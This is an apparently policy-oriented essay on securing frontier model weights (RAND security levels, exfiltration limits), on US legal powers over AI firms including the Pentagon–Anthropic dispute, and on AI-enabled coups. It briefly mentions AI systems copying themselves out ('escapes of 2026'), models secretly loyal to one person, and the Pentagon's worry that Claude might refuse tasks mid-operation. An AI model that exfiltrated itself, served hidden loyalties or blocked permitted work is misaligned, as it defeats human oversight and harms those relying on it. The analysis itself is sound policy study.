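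One former OpenAI researcher said that the company's leaders understood the danger and did not care. He thought the government would at most punish them lightly for poor security, whereas they would lose their power and their chance of glory if they fell behind in the race. He admitted that he was guessing about their motives. The incentive he described is still real, whether or not China has already gained access.

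### Why silence is weak evidence

If a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights, the public might well not know. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company might not notice the theft. If it did notice, it might be reluctant to tell investors and customers that someone else had its most valuable asset. An intelligence agency that found the stolen copy in China might keep quiet to protect its source.

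Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a theft has happened. If a theft would have only a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 47%. Even if it would have a 50% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to 33%. The lack of reports also doesn't show that the spies are skilled, because there would be no reports if nobody had stolen anything.

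The distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence. MiniMax would have had little reason to send 13 million requests through fake accounts, or to switch to Anthropic's new model within a day, if it already had Claude's weights. So at least some leading Chinese companies probably lacked them. But Chinese intelligence might hold stolen weights without sharing them with a commercial developer, since every engineer who saw them could reveal the theft.

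### A leak that guards cannot stop

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from hackers and disloyal employees, but that distillation gets around all of these protections. A national project that sold access to its models could still lose capabilities this way, even if it moved every researcher to a remote, guarded site, because customers must be able to send questions and receive answers.

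Stopping most of the copying may not be enough. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil that developer's model. If American companies blocked five of the six accused companies but the sixth published its model's weights, the other five could still learn from that model.

Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it, according to AI Frontiers. Sella Nevo of RAND says there is not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets.

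Companies can look for suspicious accounts and give them worse answers, but Toner warns that this will also affect legitimate customers. Broader restrictions harm more people. In 2026, Thorbecke writes, the US government suddenly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, which locked out some of Anthropic's own employees, and it soon reversed the decision.

The surest defence is not to offer the model to the public. A government project could withhold a model more easily than a company that depends on sales, which is a point in its favour, though Anthropic held back Mythos without a government project.

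## What it takes to keep model weights from a foreign state

Withholding a model from the public stops rivals from distilling it, but the weights are still on the developer's servers, where attackers can try to copy them. A company's ability to protect them depends largely on who the attacker is. A company that can keep out a criminal gang may have little chance against a state that makes stealing its weights a top priority.

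### Five security levels

RAND (2024) turned this idea into a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, they estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed at each. Each security level (SL) on the scale is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker.

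| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on who can reach the weights; two independent layers of defence |
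| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies' standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | A hardware limit on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

A security layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Higher security levels need more independent layers because a state's hackers may know about software flaws that nobody else has found.

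RAND is less confident about the higher levels of its scale, and the highest, SL5, is an informed guess about what would be enough. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but a developer could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most top-priority ones. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national-security community. Its experts also disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a leading state's best operation.

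### How far companies have got

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on data leaving its most sensitive servers. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for states, a goal closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year uses that scale directly and recommends roughly SL4 security for a model that could fully automate AI research. These are the companies' own descriptions and targets, and neither company claims to be safe from a state's top-priority operation.

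In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national-security agencies. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could gain from the paper's advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

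The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is more hopeful about the date. In the talk *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said its goal was to make SL5 possible for American companies within three years. A year after it began, the task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They aim for 2028 or 2029, when a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the attack.

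Even the Task Force's dates may be too late for Aschenbrenner's timetable. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 would not arrive before 2031. A national project might put up guarded buildings faster, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would still have to wait for new chips. If Aschenbrenner is right about when AGI will arrive, the first system will probably have less than SL5 protection, whoever owns it.

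### Fewer people, and encryption while the model runs

The easiest way to reduce the risk from insiders is to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy them. Another 50 or so could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and about 100 could run their own code on them if the software limited the output. Everyone else would use the model through an interface that returns only answers.

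Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI companies does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally reads the full weights. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or do the work on the isolated network. Developers use some of this research to check whether a model is safe, so the restriction hinders safety work as well as slowing development.

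Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing does both inside a sealed part of the hardware, which holds the key, runs only code that the company has approved, and releases only the model's answers. An attacker who took over the rest of the machine would find only encrypted weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's ordinary processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical tampering with the chip. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would leak alone. Chipmakers have to build the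 fixes into the silicon, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

### Limiting what can leave

Because model weights are so large, a developer can protect them by tightly limiting how fast data can leave the site where they are stored. If a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and its site can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying out all the weights would take about 116 days.

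- The weights take up 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or one terabyte.
- At 100,000 bytes a second, sending them takes 10 million seconds.
- There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the copy takes about 116 days.

Copying the weights over the whole connection would take 116 days, which gives the security team nearly four months to notice the theft. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could not use the whole connection, because that would slow legitimate traffic. Using a tenth of it would take more than three years. Even at full speed, the stolen model would be about four months old when the copy finished, and China's best models are already only about that far behind.

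The thief can finish sooner by compressing the weights. Models often work nearly as well with less precise numbers, and storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the time to 58 days. RAND advises developers to assume that weights can shrink at least tenfold. It also suggests a much tighter limit at SL4, where a site might send out no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second for this model.

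| What the thief sends | At 100 kilobytes a second | At RAND's 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights, 1 terabyte | 116 days | 20 years |
| Weights compressed to half the size | 58 days | 10 years |
| Weights compressed tenfold | 12 days | 2 years |

An insider could avoid the limit by carrying the weights out on a memory card, since a terabyte fits on one the size of a fingernail. An employee with enough authority might also approve an extra copy at a badly guarded site, or raise the limit if it is only a software setting. RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware, for instance with a cable that cannot carry more data, and a ban on personal devices near the servers. The same hardware would slow down an AI system that tried to copy itself out, which is a current concern after the escapes of 2026.

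The main cost of limiting output is lost sales. An answer appearing at 50 words a second uses about 300 bytes a second, so the site in the example could serve about 330 customers at once, or about five at RAND's limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because their SL5 network has no public service. They expect its first user to be a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a company could still sell weaker models from less protected servers. But its investors would probably resist if they expected income from the best model, unless someone else paid.

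### Isolated networks and trusted parts

At SL5 the network has no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks inside the main one. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that staff have tested and signed, so researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Experiments would run outside the enclave, and anything that needed the weights would wait for approval.

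SL5's limit on outgoing data could be a serious problem for training. A developer that trained one model across data centres in two states would exceed the limit if it sent updates over a network, so it would have to carry them between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of doing this once a day, but they do not know whether training would work that way. If it would not, the developer would have to train the model at one very large site to meet SL5.

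An isolated facility also has to bring in outside material, some of which may be malicious. Text from the internet can contain examples planted to corrupt a model during training, and no existing filter reliably catches those planted by a skilled attacker. Iran had invested heavily in protecting its isolated nuclear facilities, but the Stuxnet worm reached them through their suppliers.

Suppliers are also a danger to a data centre. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. An altered chip would be much worse, because it could bypass every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues propose that buyers vet their suppliers' suppliers, X-ray important parts and test a sample of chips before accepting the rest. They would also send traffic between buildings through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one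 would not expose it. Buyers have no such choice of maker for advanced processors, because TSMC makes nearly all of them.

### Guarded sites and vetted staff

An SL5 building is modeled on the SCIF, the sealed government facility where Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work. It generally has no windows. Shielding in the walls blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled eavesdropper can use to recover data. People enter through a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed, and nobody may be in the facility alone.

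The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that ordinary data-centre standards rarely cover those signals. It also warns that normal monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that shutting down machines to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. A manager who sees something odd in the logs therefore has to decide whether to stop a training run over a possible false alarm.

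Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and those with the most access also sit for interviews, as do their references. The company checks the top tier again every 13 months. Staff in that tier have to report foreign contacts and travel, and accept limits on where they can work next. But a private employer cannot search intelligence files, so an applicant with a well-hidden link to a foreign intelligence service may pass. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting would be good enough for SL5.

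Government clearance checks are more thorough, but they take months and sometimes years. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of the top AI researchers came from China, based on where they took their first degrees. Many of them might never get a clearance. If American companies turned them away, some would go to work for Chinese ones. Other researchers might dislike the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

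Nevo answers that only the small groups working directly on the weights need the strictest rules. The loss of talent from those groups could be modest, but it would be much larger if the whole core team moved to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner expects it to.

### What only a state can supply

Several of these defences depend on powers that companies lack. The table shows how a private company might benefit from each without becoming part of the government.

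| Help | Why a company cannot do it alone | How it could receive the help |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-intelligence | It cannot tap a suspected spy's phone or read a foreign agency's messages | The FBI investigates and warns the company |
| Clearances | It cannot search government files, and lying to an employer is rarely a crime | The Pentagon's clearance agency vets staff, as it does for defence contractors |
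| Physical defence | Its guards could not hold off soldiers or missiles | It puts its most sensitive servers on a military base or at a national laboratory |
| Threat reports | Agencies classify much of what they know about foreign hackers | Cleared employees read the secret version, and other staff get a summary |
| Realistic tests | It lacks a state's hacking tools | Government hackers attack its systems by agreement and report the flaws |

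Gekker and colleagues recommend versions of most of these measures. A company that accepted all of them would still not count as a government project under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test. The United States already does something similar for the firms that build its weapons.

The US government has also begun to help AI companies with standards. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, held a workshop in July whose programme included RAND's SL3 standard, the Task Force's SL5 draft and a government framework for data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST also released a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres, as the AI Action Plan had proposed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop better ways of auditing software for attacks, since a leading AI company may have billions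 of lines of code.

Government help in protecting model weights faces several obstacles. Clearances usually come with classified contracts, so a company without one may need a new legal route to get them. Agencies may hesitate to share their best intelligence with several competing companies, any of which could leak it. Companies also have too little reason to pay for this protection themselves, so the government might have to share the cost or make the measures compulsory.

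A government can also deter theft by threatening sanctions, which no company can credibly do against China. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence policy, setting out how the United States would respond to theft or sabotage, as the top priority. The threat might backfire, though, because publicly declaring a data centre vital also shows enemies which site to target.

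A company could receive nearly everything on the list without a national project. A national project would make decisions faster, since officials could order a measure instead of negotiating it with each company. This would matter if a company refused help or delayed for years, but it is a much smaller advantage than the one Aschenbrenner claims when he says that private companies cannot protect the weights.

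### The spies at Los Alamos

State secrets leak too. The NSA tightened its rules and began requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks only after its contractor Edward Snowden had taken its files. The more relevant case is the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its fences and mail censorship.

At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team and worked on the plutonium bomb. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he offered his help to Soviet intelligence. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. The fourth, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, did not become publicly known as a spy until 2019. The first Soviet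 bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Better vetting might have caught Fuchs. He had been a communist in Germany, and British officials cleared him despite reports of it. The Americans relied on the British judgement. The allies Aschenbrenner wants in his project would also bring people someone else had vetted. Hall would have been harder to catch because he was a teenager with no history of spying. Both men acted mainly from conviction, so a search for debts or bribes would have missed them.

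The Los Alamos spies, though, carried out descriptions of the bomb, not the plutonium, which the Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make. Their theft was more like stealing algorithmic secrets than stealing weights, since nobody can memorise a terabyte, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop someone from sharing what they remember about how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them.

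So Los Alamos is good evidence that a national project would lose some of its methods to spies, but weaker evidence that it would lose its weights. It also gives little reason to think a company would do better, since both would recruit many of the same researchers and depend on the same agencies to catch the spies among them. Security may also delay a rival for less time now. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb from Fuchs's description, but a developer that already had the chips could use a stolen training method in its next model.

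## What money and legal power a government could add

A government could help build a model as well as guard it, by paying for computers or ordering companies to cooperate. Its money matters less than it once would have, because a few companies now spend a larger share of the economy on data centres than NASA spent at its peak. Pooling those companies' chips and speeding up their electricity supply could still make a big difference. American law makes it fairly easy for a president to make suppliers move faster, but much harder to take over a company.

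### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private AI chips and spent on the scale of its biggest past projects. That run would use roughly 10,000 times as many calculations as training GPT-4 and come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

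They reached it in two ways. The first starts from a budget:

1. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. (The Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4% covers only Apollo.)
2. The project spends that much for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
3. A dollar buys 22 billion calculations a second in the first year, and 30% more in each year after that. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed.
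4. The chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their theoretical speed.

Multiplied together:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The second method starts from the supply of chips. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and projected that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Running them all for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. The two methods give about 6,000 and 14,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and the headline figure lies between them.

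The 27 million chips would be nearly all the AI computing power in the country. To use them on one model, the project would have to take the chips that companies use to serve customers, and a bank that relied on Claude or ChatGPT would have to manage without it for more than three months. Combining the companies' resources without extra spending looks more plausible. Berg and Ho think this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

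The project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could steer much of it to one site. It could also divert power from existing plants to the big data centres planned at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. That would take under 3% of Texas's generating capacity, or about 6% of Pennsylvania's.

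The 7.4 gigawatt estimate looks low to me. Berg and Ho seem to assume that a chip doing 40% of the calculations it could do draws 40% of its maximum power, but a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of power. The true need could be twice as high, which is more than all the planned gas plants would supply.

They also leave out the smaller test runs that developers need before trusting a much larger one. They admit that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and also cut off its supply of chips.

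### Three times Apollo, without the government

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 2.4% of US GDP and three times Berg and Ho's annual budget of $244 billion. Much of it pays for ordinary cloud computing or for serving customers, so none of the four could put anything close to the total into one training run. Still, a government project with Berg and Ho's budget would raise total spending by only a third.

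Extra money may not buy many more chips. If manufacturers already sell all they can make, a new buyer with $244 billion would mostly push up the price. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists chips, energy and investor sentiment as possible bottlenecks for AI growth. Government money would matter much more if investors lost confidence or if a project stopped selling its best models.

The government's more useful contribution is to do what companies can't do for themselves. It could pool the chips of rival companies, which have little reason to share them and might break antitrust law if they did. It could also require a turbine factory to fill a data-centre company's order first. The Energy Department can order power plants to keep running in an emergency, as it did with ageing coal plants in 2025. The government also controls the main permits on federal land, though elsewhere state and local officials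 can delay a power line for years.

### The Defense Production Act

A priority order under the Defense Production Act could move a contractor building a power plant for an AGI project ahead of every commercial customer waiting for a turbine. The Manhattan Project had a similar top priority rating. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic.

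The Act suits AI models less well than chips and turbines, which factories already make for anyone who pays. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are regular terms of sale, and that a model without safeguards is a product it does not supply.

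Another exception covers things that a company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. That might protect the most valuable model, one that a developer keeps in-house to speed up its research. A president could have these rules rewritten, but a court might then have to decide whether the Act itself covers what the old rules exempted.

A president would need the Act's power over distribution to pool chips. The president can use it on a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might well qualify, but taking every chip from every cloud customer would cause the kind of disruption that Congress wanted to limit.

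The Act also lets the government expand production through loans and advance purchases, using money that Congress provides. Officials can use the Act to demand information from an industry, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act expires every few years unless Congress renews it.

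### Secrecy and exports

The executive order that governs classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a president cannot simply classify a company's research. If OpenAI developed a training method under a classified contract, the method could be secret from the start, but officials would have to persuade the company to keep it secret if it had used its own money.

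Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates free speech.

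Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI the same way. That law might work for something narrow, such as the weights of models above a certain capability, but it would be hard to apply to the underlying mathematics, which thousands of people around the world already know.

Invention secrecy orders are easier to avoid. Under a 1951 law, if a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application could harm national security, the patent office can keep the application secret and forbid the inventor to publish the invention. Thousands of these orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation. But a company can avoid them by not applying for patents, and AI developers usually protect their best methods by keeping them secret.

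Export controls fit AI better, because they cover technology as well as goods. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague on a work visa, the law generally treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Officials could therefore require a licence before a Chinese citizen on such a visa worked with a frontier model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Export controls generally don't cover weights that a company has already published, and the government can't use them to make a company train a model.

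### Buying a share

The government bought its 9.9% stake in Intel with $8.9 billion that Congress had already set aside for chipmaking. It has no similar fund for AI developers, which are also worth far more than Intel. Reports of Anthropic's value when it went public in November 2026 range from about $1.3 trillion, in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, to almost $2 trillion. Even at the lower figure, a 9.9% stake would cost about $126 billion.

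A president has cheaper options. The government could accept a gift, such as the 5% that OpenAI offered, if the law allowed it to hold the shares. It could also ask for a stake in return for something it controls, as it did when it made a special share in U.S. Steel a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese competitor. Senator Sanders' plan for the public to own half of each large AI company would need an act of Congress.

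Unlike an ordinary minority stake, a "golden share" carries special rights that could let officials veto particular decisions, such as moving a data centre abroad. But a government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it delays that company's next model, which creates a conflict of interest if the same government is supposed to judge whether the model is safe.

### Seizing a company

Taking a whole company would be much more expensive. The Constitution requires compensation, which courts usually base on market value, so Anthropic's owners could claim more than a trillion dollars. The Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that trade secrets can also be property, so an order to hand over weights or training methods might lead to a very large claim too. The duty to compensate owners would not itself prevent a lawful seizure.

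A president also needs legal authority to seize private property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, by six votes to three. In an opinion that has guided later courts, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its will. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

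A president who seized OpenAI on his own authority would be in much the same position as Truman. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces and Congress has authorised the purchase. Government lawyers might argue that a data centre is a plant and a model is one of the "articles" the law covers. But Congress had factories in mind, and taking possession of a building would not oblige the researchers to keep working there.

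### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best test so far of how much pressure a government can put on a frontier developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, so only the contract enforced these limits.

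In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. Who should decide which uses to allow is a separate question from what the government could do when a company refused.

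On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needs it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Enforced literally, the ban could have shut Anthropic down, because Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, both sell to the military.

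Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it can force a company to remove a model's limits. He instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which let him exclude a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate what it sells. One law covers sensitive military systems, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies more widely. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before. Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

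#### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company had been given no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The law also did not let Hegseth order a general boycott. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Hegseth's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

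The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because the country was at war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, too, requires malicious intent.

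The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority in Washington thought that it acted because contract negotiations had failed, and that Anthropic's public criticism played no part. I find Judge Lin more convincing on this point, because the Pentagon's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

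The Washington ruling could affect many other suppliers. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply-chain risk. An AI company that wanted to keep any limit on military use would have to take seriously the possibility of being designated one too.

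On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as I can tell, the court had not announced a decision by early December. For now the broad boycott is blocked, but the Pentagon can still tell its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

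#### How much leverage the Pentagon had

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It nevertheless raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The next day Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

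Officials also found Anthropic hard to do without. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and other agencies worked with the company on Mythos.

A designation is an odd tool for building a national project, because it could stop a developer from selling to the Pentagon without forcing that developer to build AGI for the government. Its main use would be to frighten other companies into accepting the government's terms.

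### How far a president could go without Congress

These are my judgements of what existing law would probably allow.

| Step | Could a president do it alone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy models and set the terms of military contracts | Yes | The company can decline, at the risk of a designation |
| Put orders for turbines and chips ahead of commercial ones | Yes | Congress has to have provided the money |
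| Keep weights from foreign countries and foreign staff | Largely | Published models are mostly out of reach |
| Reserve most of the country's AI chips for one project | Perhaps, in a grave emergency | Court challenges and claims for compensation |
| Make a company supply a model without its usual limits | Doubtful | No court has ruled on it |
| Order a company to stop training a model | Probably not | No law requires a licence to train one |
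| Merge the leading companies or take ownership of them | No, unless they agree | The steel seizure case, and the cost of compensation |

A president could therefore start a project with willing companies by signing contracts with them and removing obstacles. The project could meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government project if the contracts gave officials a copy of the model and enough control over its training. The president would still need Congress to pay for anything on Apollo's scale, unless the companies' investors covered most of the cost. Forcing unwilling companies together would almost certainly require a new law.

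A president has more power in practice than the law allows, because companies may give in before a court rules. Anthropic waited six months for its victory in California, and it had the money to wait. Truman held the steel mills for less than two months before he lost in court. If AI were advancing as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, two months might be enough for a president to get the model he wanted before losing the case.

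## Who would command the project

A president who obtained the world's most capable AI system, lawfully or before a court could stop him, could use it at home as well as abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner would still rather trust the government with it than a company. In *Situational Awareness*, he points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that the country doesn't guard against this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. It relies on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. OpenAI's safeguards did much worse. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

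Critics of a single project agree that the older institutions have worked, but doubt that they would keep working once AI systems had replaced many of the people those institutions depend on.

### Soldiers who refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he did not obey. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. If the troops had been robots trained to obey the president, the vote might not have happened.

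Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a check on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can disobey, resign or talk to a journalist, but AI systems doing the same jobs could be loyal to one person. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligent system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a good soldier puts them above orders.

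Refusal is an imperfect check even now. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. The two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than do it, but the third in line carried out the order. Their departures still warned the public that something was wrong, a warning it would not get from an AI system that carried out the order.

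An army could end up with robots loyal to the head of state even if nobody planned a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A coup would not require the whole army to consist of robots, because a small force can win if the rest of the army stays in barracks. Davidson and colleagues report that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

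All this assumes AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy. Most of the routes below also depend on armies or governments relying heavily on it.

### Routes to power

The table sets out five routes that Davidson and colleagues describe. The comparison in the last two columns goes somewhat further than theirs.

| Route | With one national project | With several companies |
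|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys a leader's illegal orders | Easier if one project supplies every system | Possible if any supplier agrees to build it |
| A model secretly serves one person | Harder to detect, because no outsider has equal expertise | Rivals' models can help to test and watch it |
| A few people hack the army's AI systems | Easier if the systems share the same flaws | Harder if the systems differ |
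| Robots secretly build a private force | Harder for an executive; an official could hide it in a classified budget | Possible for a company with a near-monopoly |
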